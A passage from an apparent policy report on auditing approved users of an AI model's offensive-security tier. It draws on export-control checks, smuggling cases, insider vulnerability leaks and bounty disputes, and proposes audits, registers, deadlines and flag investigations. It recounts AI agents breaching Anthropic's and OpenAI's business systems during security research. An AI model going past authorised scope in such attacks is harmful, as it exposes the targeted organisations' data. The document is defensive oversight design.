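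- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the user refused or the office didn't exist.

An unfavourable rating should put the company on an internal watch list and give investigators a lead. An unverified rating should also put the company on the watch list, and may put it on a public list.

The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence goods. It treats a refusal to cooperate as a reason for an unfavourable finding.

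| | Commerce | Blue Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,840 completed (54 before a licence, 1,786 after shipment) | More than 390 started, more than 350 closed |
| Countries | 73 | 82 |
| Unfavourable | No share in the main text of the annual report | 27% of closed cases |
| Commonest reasons | Not given | Refusal to cooperate (55), damaging information about the foreign party or its unreliability (29), no confirmation of the order or receipt (20) |

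The Commerce figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, and the Blue Lantern figures from a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The best recent evidence on Commerce's results is the inspector general's count of 676 Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which 38 (6%) were unfavourable and 94 (14%) unverified. The bureau told the inspector general that almost 20% were "non-favorable" and that this proved the checks work, but most of those were checks that officers couldn't complete.

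Very few people do this work. In 2022 and 2023 the bureau had 11 officers and one analyst abroad, spread over ten locations. Two agents based in the United States travelled to countries outside the officers' areas. The bureau's system recorded 2,988 checks of all kinds over those two years, or about 136 a year per officer if the 11 officers had done them all.

### Why the unfavourable share is not the rate of diversion

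Both agencies choose cases because something about them looks risky. Blue Lantern staff keep a watch list of about 295,000 names and reviewed more than 173,000 possible matches in fiscal 2025. Those matches and other sources led to fewer than 400 checks. The 27% therefore describes exports that officials already had reasons to doubt, and doesn't measure the share of all American arms exports that are diverted.

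Many unfavourable findings don't involve diversion. Five of the Blue Lantern findings cited a lack of secure storage. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable share rose from 17% to 50% in a year. But the region accounted for only 4% of the checks started, or roughly 16, so a few cases could explain the rise.

Commerce also selected checks inconsistently. Eight specialists picked the Russia-related checks, and most of them didn't know or use the bureau's main guide to choosing targets. One looked at transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back five years. A change in the share of unfavourable checks could therefore reflect a change in who picked them.

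The inspector general and the bureau disagree about how many checks are enough. A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal 2024 against nearly 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, about one in 10,000. In its reply to the Russia audit, the bureau objected to such comparisons because most US exports are outside its authority or, like farm produce, pose little risk. It also refused to work out an appropriate number of checks, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. Its concern about quotas is reasonable, but nobody can judge whether 174 checks is too few without an estimate of how many shipments are risky.

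A check also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Of 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open long after they should have been closed, and officers never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system couldn't send reminders. In the Russia-related cases, specialists failed to open a lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks, and one company did not go on the watch list until 706 days after its check closed.

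An AI company could avoid much of this with ordinary administrative measures. Each audit would have a named owner, a deadline and an automatic reminder, and nobody could close an unfavourable result until someone had acted on it.

### The deadline for blocked checks

Commerce used to wait a long time for checks in China because officials there were slow to schedule them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) explains the deadline Commerce introduced in October 2022. If a host government's inaction still prevents a check 60 days after the request, the bureau can place the foreign company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days of inaction, the bureau begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

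The first listing makes sales to the company inconvenient, because exporters can no longer use licence exceptions and need a signed statement from the company for goods that require no licence. Under the second, which is close to a ban, exporters need a licence for every item subject to the bureau's rules and can usually expect a refusal.

For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on 7 October 2022, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on 6 December. Nine days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) announced the removal of 25 Chinese companies from its restricted lists after successful checks and the move of nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Another 27 Chinese parties were removed from the Unverified List in August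 2023.

The timing supports the bureau's claim that the deadline led to progress on checks in China. The deadline did not get Russia to allow checks, since Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had little to gain by cooperating. A deadline works on people who want to keep what they would lose by missing it, and most approved users of an AI model want to keep their access.

The policy also penalised companies for their government's behaviour, and many of these companies turned out to be legitimate. This is defensible only because being on the first list means that a check is incomplete, without accusing the company of diversion, and because a company comes off the list after a successful check.

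The threat also has to be credible. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that the bureau added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The gap followed a trade truce with China. By November 2026 the bureau was adding companies again, including the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six others. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the rule cites a risk of chip diversion but no actual diversion. An AI company might be tempted to pause its own deadline for a large customer that is late.

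### What missing records meant in Ukraine

In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the military equipment sent to Ukraine that needs the closest tracking, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. US staff are supposed to record the serial numbers and keep the inventory up to date. As of June 2023, inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion of this equipment, 59% of its total value. The US had too few staff to do the counting, and the war limited where they could go.

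The report's scope didn't include determining whether anyone had diverted a weapon. The Pentagon said it had seen no credible evidence of diversion. An inventory could be overdue because a missile had been sold, but also because a soldier had recently fired it or was carrying it in a trench that no inspector could visit.

GAO reported in March 2024 that Pentagon staff sometimes recorded weapons as delivered while they were still in transit, so an entry in the database didn't prove that Ukraine had the item. Blue Lantern had also suspended routine checks in Ukraine after the invasion and relied on consultations with the Ukrainian embassy in Washington, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. It resumed limited site visits in fiscal 2023. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), which covered arms transfers generally, found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations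 by foreign partners as of February 2025.

An AI company will also have to deal with incomplete files. If a tester can't produce an authorisation for a session, the test may have been illegal, or the client may have approved it by phone. The auditor should record the authorisation as missing, then try to confirm whether the client approved the test. The company should report missing documents and confirmed misuse as separate numbers so that readers don't count missing documents as misuse.

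### What smuggled chips show about paper declarations

Complete paperwork can be just as misleading. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. Prosecutors allege that the group sent servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to a Southeast Asian company and then on to Chinese customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

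The indictment describes an effort to pass inspections. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw broken dummies and the real machines had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce inspection, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun also answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

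Other deceptions were simpler. In one case, the declared buyer was a real-estate company that, prosecutors say, had never completed a property deal. In another, shipments left the United States with valid-looking paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that prosecutors say didn't need licences at the time. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since tightened the rules. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American, and makes exporters and data centres investigate who owns their customers.

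Much of this is still alleged, and these cases can't be used to estimate how often declarations are false. But they show that a determined buyer can make the documents agree with each other, and apparently with a count of physical objects too. An auditor therefore needs at least one piece of evidence that the person being audited didn't supply and couldn't alter. In the real-estate case, a few questions about the buyer's past business might have revealed more than a close reading of its purchase forms.

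### Comparing sessions with documents

An approved user of a model has no server to show an inspector. The user has sessions, and the documents that should explain them.

| Document | What the auditor compares | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Signed test authorisation | Targets and dates in the session | The client extended the test by phone |
| Client contract | The client and the kind of work | A parent company signed it |
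| Seat list | The person who ran the session | The firm added a new starter late |
| Report delivered | The findings and the systems tested | The client cancelled halfway through |

The 40-person testing firm from the schedules above, which has 24 seats, might run 1,200 sessions in a quarter. The AI company, not the firm, should choose which ones to audit. It might pick 20 at random and another 10 that its automated signals flagged. The auditor reads each session, identifies the target, and asks the firm for the matching documents.

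One session on 14 October concerns a water company's remote-access system. The firm produces an authorisation for 6 to 24 October that lists the system, a contract, and a report describing the same flaw as the session. The tester also held a seat that day, so the session passes. On 2 November, the same tester adapts an exploit to a device at a logistics company, and the firm has no authorisation for it. The tester says the device was a copy in the firm's laboratory. Laboratory records could support this. If they don't, and the logistics company has never heard of the firm, the auditor should rate the audit unfavourable and pass it to investigators.

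To confirm an authorisation, the auditor should contact the system's owner using details from a public register, because the phone number on a forged contract will probably reach the forger. The auditor need only ask whether the owner permitted this firm to test these systems on these dates, and doesn't have to mention what the tester found.

Working backwards from the documents is also worthwhile. If the firm delivered reports to nine clients but its sessions concern eleven organisations, the auditor should ask who the other two are. An auditor who starts only from a sample of sessions could easily miss them.

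A 30-day retention period would leave a quarterly auditor with only the last month of text. The AI company could draw its random sample every week, keep those sessions, and delete them when the audit closes. For this firm, that means keeping about 20 of 1,200 sessions longer than usual, which the contract should disclose. Drawing the sample early also prevents the firm from altering its logs after it hears about the audit.

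Where the customer holds the text, the AI company could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each session, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor would recompute the code from the text the customer produces and compare it with the company's copy. The fingerprint should include a secret key, because otherwise somebody could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint. Fingerprinting would prevent a customer from substituting an innocent session, but not from claiming to have lost the original, which is another reason to set a minimum retention period.

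This audit would miss some misuse. A tester who has permission to attack a bank's network might keep a copy of the customer records they find, and every document would still match. An employee who attacks their own employer would pass the audit, just as they would pass the automated scope checks. An independent researcher has no client to contact, so the auditor can only examine the laboratory set-up, the software maker's published rules for researchers, and any reports the researcher sent to the maker.

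A small sample can also miss rare misuse. If 5% of the firm's sessions were outside its scope, 20 random sessions would have a 64% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were, the chance would fall to 18%, and the auditor would have to read about 265 sessions to raise it to 95%. Some of the sample should therefore come from sessions flagged by automated signals.

### How many accounts to audit

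If a company audits a random share *a* of its accounts each quarter, choosing each sample independently, the chance that it audits a given account at least once in a year is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴.

| Share audited each quarter | Chance of an audit within a year | Chance of recognising misuse, if audits miss half | Average wait for a first audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 9.3% | Five years |
| 25% | 68% | 34% | One year |

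The third column halves the second, which is correct if a user who gets past one audit would also get past the next. If each audit instead had an independent 50% chance of detecting misuse, the figures would be 9.6% for the 5% programme and 41% for the 25% programme. Either way, random audits of 5% of accounts each quarter will miss about nine in ten misusers over a year, and audits of 25% will miss more than half.

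Suppose the company has 600 approved organisations and each audit takes three working days. Auditing 5% a quarter means 120 audits a year, which two people could manage. Auditing 25% a quarter means 600 audits a year, which would take about eight people. The company would do better to vary the rate by tier. If 60 of the organisations have offensive access, it could audit 25% of those and 2% of the rest each quarter. That is about 26 audits a quarter, fewer than the 30 under a flat 5%. Each organisation with offensive access would have a 68% chance of being audited within the year.

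A sensible way to choose accounts for audit is to draw them at random and add any in the offensive tiers that have gone 18 months without an audit. Auditing 25% of customers each quarter in rotation would cover everybody in a year, but a customer audited in January would know it was safe from another audit until the following January.

Random audits can also provide an estimate of the base rate of misuse, which neither Commerce nor Blue Lantern can get from cases chosen for risk. If 120 randomly chosen audits found no misuse, and the audits were perfectly accurate, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 2.5%. If audits recognised only half of all misuse, the limit would be about 5%. These limits are loose, but they tighten as audits accumulate. The company has to keep the random results separate from the risk-based ones, or it will repeat the mistake of reading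 Blue Lantern's 27% as a rate of diversion.

### Client confidentiality and independent auditors

A testing firm's strongest objection is that the documents belong partly to its clients, whose contracts may forbid the firm even to reveal that they are clients.

Blacking out the client's name protects the client but prevents the auditor from confirming the authorisation with them, which is the one check a dishonest firm can't easily fake. An independent audit firm is a better solution. Its staff could read the session and the contract on the customer's premises, take no copies, and contact the client under a confidentiality agreement. The AI company would receive a rating, the number of sessions examined and a description of any violation, but no client names unless the result was unfavourable. Testing firms could add a clause permitting this to new contracts, so they don't have to ask each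 client for consent during an audit.

The AI company should hire and pay the auditor, because an auditor hired and paid by the customer has a reason to be lenient. Many firms with the right skills also sell penetration tests, and a customer would be right to object to a competitor reading its methods. The customer should therefore be able to reject an auditor for a conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement.

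Auditors need relevant skills as much as independence. GAO found that Commerce lacked reasonable assurance that the staff it borrowed from another agency to check firearms exports were qualified and impartial. An auditor who has never run a penetration test might report routine exploit work as an attack, or accept a weak excuse. Some audits should therefore go to a second auditor who doesn't know the first one's rating. If the two auditors often disagree, the company shouldn't remove anyone based on a single audit.

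Independent audits still intrude on honest users. Under the design above, an outside auditor reads 30 of the firm's 1,200 sessions, or 2.5%. This is easier to justify for exploit development than for defensive work. For defensive work, the auditor could start with account records and documents, and open a session only if those don't match. The notice that users get about monitoring should cover audits too.

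### When a customer refuses an audit

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that refusal was the leading reason for unfavourable Blue Lantern findings, and that Commerce has cited "dilatory and evasive conduct" during checks as one ground for adding companies to the Entity List. An AI company should treat an unexplained refusal as a ground for suspension too, even though it doesn't prove misuse, because the company lowered its safeguards on the understanding that it could verify the work.

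The contract should state this before access begins, with a deadline much shorter than Commerce's 120 days. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who did serious damage with one stolen key in about three weeks. A company could give customers ten working days to produce the documents. If a customer missed that deadline, the company would mark the account unverified and contact a senior person outside the team that uses the model. If the customer still hadn't cooperated after 20 working days, the company would suspend its access to the tier until the audit was finished. The customer could keep using the ordinary model with its standard safeguards.

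Some customers will be willing to cooperate with an audit but unable to, because a client may refuse to let them show the contract or a government may have classified the test. Like the Chinese companies that couldn't be checked because officials wouldn't schedule a visit, these customers should be offered another way to verify their use, such as an auditor with a security clearance or a sample of work for a different client. A firm responding to a live attack should get more time. If none of these options works, the AI company should withhold offensive access for that work, because it would have only the customer's word for how the access was used.

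## Tracking the vulnerabilities that approved users find

An audit can't catch a tester who finds a flaw during authorised work, reports it honestly to the client, and then also sells it. The AI company has a chance of noticing only if it keeps track of the flaw after the session ends.

### How a flaw gets from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the maker never intended, such as run their own code on a stranger's computer. If the maker doesn't know about it yet, security people call it a zero-day. The finder usually writes proof-of-concept code, a short program that shows the flaw is real, and reports the flaw privately to the maker. The maker checks the report and releases a patch, which customers install, sometimes months later.

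Many companies encourage such reports with a bug bounty programme. The company lists the systems that outsiders may test, sets rules for testing them, and pays for valid reports. Some hire a platform such as HackerOne to receive and sort the reports. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes a typical route, in which HackerOne's staff check each report, GitLab's engineers fix the flaw, and the details may become public 90 days later.

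More people learn about the flaw at each stage, and any of them could misuse it.

| Stage | Who knows | How they could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder and close colleagues | Sell an exploit or use it |
| Private report | Staff at the platform and the maker | Claim the bounty themselves, or pass the report on |
| Early warning | Security firms preparing defences | Leak it before customers have a patch |
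| Patch released | Anyone who studies the patch | Attack customers who haven't installed it |

Selling a vulnerability can pay far more than reporting it. In September 2026 a start-up called Hacktron AI earned a $6,500 bug bounty for using Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*). In 2023 a Russian broker was publicly offering up to $20 million for some phone exploits. Phone exploits are much harder to build, so the comparison is a bit unfair, but a professional who is short of money will still know that selling can pay more.

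### Leaks by people who received reports

In 2022, a HackerOne employee took flaws that researchers had reported through the platform and offered them to the affected customers under another name. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April. On 22 June, according to The Stack (2022), a customer complained about a suspicious report. It looked like an ordinary duplicate, since two researchers often find the same flaw, but the customer doubted that it was a coincidence.

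The Hacker News (2022) reported that HackerOne identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, then dismissed them on 30 June. The employee had contacted seven customers. According to Makologics, investigators traced payments to link a fake researcher account to the employee. HackerOne gave no total for the bounties in any of these reports. It was still considering legal action when TechRadar published *HackerOne employee stole bug reports and collected the bounties*, and no prosecution appears to have been made public since.

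This employee was fairly easy to catch because they sold each flaw to a company that already had the original report. If they had sold the flaws to a criminal group instead, no company would have received a duplicate report.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms advance details of flaws so that they can prepare defences before attackers work out what a patch fixes. In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. Proof-of-concept code was online within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own code in it, and it contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had given its partners.

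About seven weeks after the patch, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security firm, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement, as Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update*. Microsoft declined to explain how it had identified the firm. It based the expulsion on its own investigation, and no court tested the finding.

The evidence for a second leak, in 2025, is much weaker. MAPP partners received notices about flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reports that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint by 7 July, a day before Microsoft released a patch. The attacks breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

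Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to software makers, thought a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation. The timing is consistent with a leak, but a researcher had also demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so people outside MAPP also knew where to look. Microsoft investigated a possible leak and has not publicly named a culprit.

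Claims Journal (2025) reports that Microsoft changed the programme so that some partners no longer receive proof-of-concept code and instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The change affects Chinese firms in particular. GCN's *Microsoft halts early product access for Chinese firms* cites a 2021 Chinese law that requires companies to report security problems to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A partner obeying such a law could pass on a flaw without meaning any harm, and better vetting wouldn't prevent that.

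### Professionals who sold or misused what they knew

Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a division of the US contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US and allied governments. Between April 2022 and June 2025, he sold eight of its tools to a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes how he copied code to a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and signed contracts as "John Taylor". The first contract was worth about $240,000 and a later one $2 million. The broker promised him more than $4 million across all the contracts, and he received at least $1.3 million of it in cryptocurrency.

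In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Williams, who became general manager that month, oversaw the internal investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates, who denies having stolen anything. Williams kept selling until August 2025, 40 months after he first contacted the broker, when agents confronted him and he confessed.

A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. Prosecutors had sought $35 million.

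Nobody has publicly shown where all eight tools went. In 2025 Google found three different users of Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits. Help Net Security's *Coruna* lists them as a surveillance company's customer in February, a suspected Russian espionage group in July, and the operators of fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites in December. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) calls that origin likely in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Williams's guilty plea doesn't establish that he sold Coruna, though it is natural to suspect that he did.

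Angelo Martino misused his clients' secrets rather than a software flaw. He negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, a firm that victims hired to bargain for them. From April 2023, he secretly told the BlackCat gang how much his clients could pay and took a share of the ransoms. Five clients paid a combined $75.3 million.

Martino's official records looked fine. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* describes a chat, visible to DigitalMint and its client, a hospitality company, in which he pleaded that the client was losing money and could offer $1 million. But he also used a separate channel, which his employer couldn't see, to tell the attacker to refuse. The attacker did, and the company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

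Martino also attacked five other companies with Kevin Martin, a DigitalMint colleague, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at another security firm, Sygnia. One of the five paid about $1.2 million. DigitalMint learned of the investigation from the US Justice Department in April 2025, two years after the scheme began, and suspended Martino's access. Its own controls had detected nothing unusual. Sources cited in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* (Thaler, 2026) said the collusion first surfaced through the authorities' action against BlackCat in December 2023.

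All three men pleaded guilty. Martin and Goldberg each received four-year sentences on 30 April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. In July, Martino received a 70-month sentence. The department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that authorities had seized $10 million of his assets and that the court was due to consider restitution on 17 September.

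### When a bounty covers for something else

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had broken into its systems, and they demanded money. They had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New management discovered what had happened and disclosed the breach a year later.

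Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. A judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

As with the bounties that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed, a payment like this is no proof of good conduct.

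Companies and researchers can also honestly disagree about whether someone followed the rules. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the agents got in through third-party business software. Cathedral reported reaching salary records and internal messages.

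Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed some sales, personnel and IT data. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic says Cathedral broke Anthropic's bounty rules and overstated the risk, while Cathedral says it followed the standards of security research. No court or other outside body appears to have ruled on the dispute.

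Hacktron also got far into OpenAI's systems, compromising employees' accounts and reaching an internal code repository, and it received a bounty. So how far someone got doesn't alone show whether they broke the rules. AI agents make the problem worse because they can keep going long after they have shown that a vulnerability is real. The terms of an access tier should require users to stop once they have shown that they can get in, to copy only the data they need as proof, and to report within a day.

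Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cathedral used an access tier. If an approved user did attack the AI company that approved them, the company would be judging a case in which it was the victim, so it should ask an outsider to decide whether the user broke the rules.

### What exposed them

| Case | First sign | Time until someone noticed | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne employee | A customer doubted a duplicate report | At most 11 weeks | The company's own finding |
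| DPTech | The discoverer recognised his code online | Very soon after the leak | Microsoft's own finding |
| SharePoint | Attacks began before the patch | About two weeks after the first notice | Suspicion |
| Williams | A foreign broker had Trenchant's tools | 30 months | Guilty plea |
| Martino | Reportedly, police action against BlackCat | Two years until his employer knew | Guilty plea |
| Uber | New management looked into the payment | A year | Guilty pleas and a jury's verdict |

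In most of these cases, the first sign of misuse came from outside the organisation that had trusted the person. HackerOne's records became useful only after a customer complained. Overlaps also helped a great deal, because a report or a piece of code turned up where it should not have been. Payment trails helped later to link a known leak to a person, as with the fake account on HackerOne.

This list of six public cases probably understates how often internal detection works, because a company that catches an employee through its own monitoring can dismiss them quietly.

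An AI company can't see its customers' bank accounts, but it can take tips from software makers, customers and victims, and collect enough information about the vulnerabilities users find to recognise an overlap.

### A register of serious findings

The simplest tool is a register in which approved users record the serious flaws they find with the model's help. A flaw could count as serious if it was previously unknown, affects a product that other organisations use, and would let an attacker take control of a machine or read private data. An entry might record that a tester confirmed such a flaw in an office VPN device on 3 March, that two colleagues know about it, and that the maker received a report on 5 March and issued a reference number. The entry doesn't need to include the exploit or the location of the flaw in the code.

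Some users will forget to register a finding, and a few will avoid it deliberately. Automated monitoring can help by identifying sessions that produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a commercial product. If the user doesn't register the flaw within a few days, the company can ask why. This check will catch forgetful users more often than dishonest ones, because a careful offender could use the model for most of the research and finish the exploit elsewhere.

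One objection is that a register of unpatched flaws is itself a target. HackerOne's database was such a register, and one employee abused it within three months of getting access. Like stored prompts, a register covering hundreds of approved organisations would be exposed to theft and government demands.

The AI company can reduce this risk by leaving the full entry with the customer. The company would keep only a number, a date, the maker's name and a keyed fingerprint of the entry, like the one suggested for audited sessions. It should delete this record some time after the patch. The maker's name would still give a thief a hint, which is more useful now that the thief can use an AI model to search that maker's products for vulnerabilities. For industrial control systems and other products where an attack could endanger lives, the company might omit the name too.

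Researchers worry that somebody at the AI company will read their findings and get the credit or the bounty first. The company should deny its own vulnerability researchers access to the register and show each customer a log of who has opened that customer's entries.

### Deadlines for telling the maker

A stolen flaw is valuable only while it can be exploited. Williams's contracts paid him part of the price over time if the code kept working, and one offered $10,000 a month for support. A patch ends that income, so reporting a flaw promptly to the software's maker reduces what a dishonest user can earn from it and protects everyone who runs the software.

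The company could require users to report a serious flaw within five working days of confirming it. For publication, it could adopt the 90-day deadline used by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days. Project Zero gives makers that long to release a patch and, if the patch arrives on time, waits another 30 days for customers to install it. It cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

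The AI company should hold users to the reporting deadline, the only one they control, and let makers ask for more time before publication. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may suddenly receive 50 valid reports from AI-assisted researchers and be unable to fix them in three months. Publishing the details anyway would mostly help attackers.

A disclosure rule needs exceptions for some work. If a tester finds a mistake in a client's own system, the client should decide whom to tell. A government agency may want to keep a flaw secret and use it for espionage, and Trenchant legally serves that market. A strict rule would exclude such work, so the AI company should decide openly whether it wants those customers.

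Deadlines also can't stop a user from selling a flaw a few days before reporting it. They only shorten the time the buyer has to use it.

### Two people on sensitive work

When a tester does the most dangerous work, such as turning a new flaw in a widely used product into a reliable exploit, the company could require a colleague's approval before anyone moves the finished exploit out of the laboratory. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, yet Williams could carry it out on a portable drive. Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped him, or at least forced him to find an accomplice.

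However, the second person could be an accomplice. Martino and Martin worked at the same firm, so each might have approved the other's work. Few employees will refuse a general manager, so seniority is also a problem. The second person should come from outside the team, and the customer should rotate the job among different people.

This control covers only the channel it is attached to. DigitalMint already required the client, its lawyers and its insurer to approve negotiators' messages, but Martino used another channel. After the case, the firm moved all negotiations to a platform with full logging and assigned a founder to oversee each one. That should help, but a negotiator could still bypass the platform with a second phone.

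A rule of two slows honest users down, and independent researchers can't follow it. They could instead report each flaw to a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, so that at least someone else knows about it early.

### Comparing findings with later attacks

When attackers start using a previously unknown flaw, the AI company can check whether an approved user had already found it. This check is useful only for attacks that begin before the patch is released, because after that anyone can study the patch and work out what it fixes.

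A match might mean that the user leaked the flaw, but someone else might have found it independently. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied a different set of flaws and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Both estimates date from before AI tools were common, and the rate is very likely higher now because many people are pointing similar models at the same software. Microsoft, for example, has been extending its AI vulnerability research from Windows to Linux (Kim, 2026, *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*).

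Suppose 100 honest users each register 20 findings a year, and attackers independently find and use 1% of those flaws before a patch. The company would see about 20 matches between registered findings and attacks, even if nobody leaked anything. If another user sold two findings and attackers used both, only 2 of the roughly 22 matches would come from leaks.

Repeated matches are better evidence. If the rate were still 1% and matches were independent, an honest user with 20 findings would have about a one in 1,000 chance of three or more matches. But if AI raised the rate to 5%, the chance would be 7.5%, and seven or eight of the 100 honest users would reach three matches by coincidence. They would tend to be those working on popular products, where attackers are also looking.

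The company can look for more specific overlaps. Auriemma's code was enough to identify the 2012 leak because nobody else would have written that packet. Resemblance between exploits is weaker evidence when a model wrote them, since two strangers who ask the same model about the same flaw may get very similar code. Deliberate markers avoid this problem. A customer that shares a finding with four partners could make a different harmless change to each copy. A leaked copy would then point to one partner, unless the leaker had noticed and removed the marker.

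The number of people who knew also matters. If the maker had known about a flaw for two months before the attack, dozens of people at the maker, the platform and the security firms might have leaked it, as might the approved user. If the attack began the day after the user confirmed the flaw, and before they had told anyone, far fewer people could have leaked it. Even then, an attacker may have found the flaw years earlier. A single match is reason enough to ask the customer who knew and when, but not to restrict anyone's access.

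## Investigating a flag

When a flag arrives, the company doesn't yet know whether anyone has done anything wrong. It should take these steps in order: preserve the records, judge how urgent the case is, restrict access if harm may be under way, identify the cause, ask the user or their employer for evidence, reach a decision, and write down the reasons for it.

Suppose an AI agent running under one tester's account at the 40-person testing firm from earlier starts trying to break into a payroll company at 2:40 on a Sunday morning. The monitoring system raises a flag because the payroll company isn't on the firm's list of registered tests.

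### The first hour

If the AI company holds the conversation text, it should exempt the flagged session and the same user's recent sessions from deletion, and copy the sign-in and device records. It should leave the other 23 seat holders' conversations alone unless something links them to the case. If the customer holds the text, the relevant files should lock automatically when a session is flagged. Otherwise the AI company would have to ask the customer's administrator, who may be the suspect, to preserve them.

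A flag's urgency depends on what could happen in the next few hours, not on how guilty the user looks. An attack on a real payroll company needs immediate attention, while a strange request about a laboratory machine can wait until Monday.

If harm may be under way, the company should pause only what it must to stop it, which here means the agent's session and its key. If *p* is the chance that the flag is correct, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the harm it would do to an honest user, pausing is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. In the earlier example, about 8% of first flags were correct, so *H* would have to be at least 11 times *C*. After a second review raised the share to 59%, 0.7 times *C* would be enough. Stopping one agent for two hours on a Sunday would disrupt an honest tester very little, and a break-in could expose thousands of people's bank details,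 so the company should pause the agent before it knows who is to blame.

It should also phone the payroll company if the attack may have at least partly succeeded, because the company needs to check its systems whatever the cause is.

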